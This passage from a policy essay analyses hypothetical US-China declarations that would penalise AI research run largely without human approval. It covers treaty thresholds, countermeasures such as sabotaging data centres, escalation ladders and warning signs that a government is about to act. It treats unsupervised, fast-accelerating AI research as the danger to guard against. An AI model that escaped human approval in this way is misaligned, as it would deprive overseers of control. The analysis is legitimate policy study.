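> Neither country will allow AI research that uses more than half of its computing power over any thirty days on experiments no person has approved (trigger). If one government presents evidence of such research and the other does not stop it within seven days, the first may use means short of armed force to disable the computers involved (response). Neither will interfere with a laboratory that keeps this share below 20 percent (assurance).

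The agreement would give sabotage a better legal basis. International law lets a state take countermeasures short of force against a country that has broken an obligation to it, and without an agreement China has no obligation to keep people in charge of its AI research. Both governments would probably be reluctant to permit attacks on their own companies, so a real agreement might use cancelled chip sales instead of sabotage. The delay is also a problem, because a laboratory could run unsupervised for 37 days before anyone was allowed to act. If automation made its research ten times as fast, it would do about a year's work in that time.

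Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder. Illustration A commits the president to a high rung at once, and Illustration C rules out the highest one. Only the French text keeps every rung available, because it names hardly any of them.

### Signs that a declaration is near

The best early sign of a declaration would be a government applying a new rule to its own laboratories. If Washington began requiring companies to report how much of their research ran without human approval, it would be collecting the figures it needed to set a threshold for rivals. It might have purely domestic reasons for the rule, so an observer should also watch for official complaints that foreign laboratories do not follow it.

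Governments often release evidence before they act on it. Washington published photographs of the missile sites in Cuba in 1962 and disclosed intelligence about Russian plans before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Declassified images of a Chinese data centre, with claims about what its computers were doing, would be a strong sign that a government was preparing to act. So would a published legal opinion that an AI project can amount to an imminent attack.

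A formal Chinese Foreign Ministry statement or a *People's Daily* editorial about unsupervised research in American laboratories would be a strong sign. It would be even more worrying if it named a particular activity instead of complaining about American hegemony.

Allies would probably hear about the declaration early, especially those with large data centres on their territory. Some of their officials would probably talk to journalists. Delegates to the Super Intelligence Dialogue might start arguing about what counts as human approval. That could mean they were close to a joint text, or that one government was testing a threshold it meant to declare alone.

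Military exercises are a weaker sign, because armed forces rehearse many things they never do. The Force's February report will be more informative if it discusses foreign projects, and especially if it recommends a response to them.

After a serious accident or an act of sabotage, most of these signs might never appear. Carter took about a month to announce his threshold, and Israel stated its own the day after it bombed Osirak.
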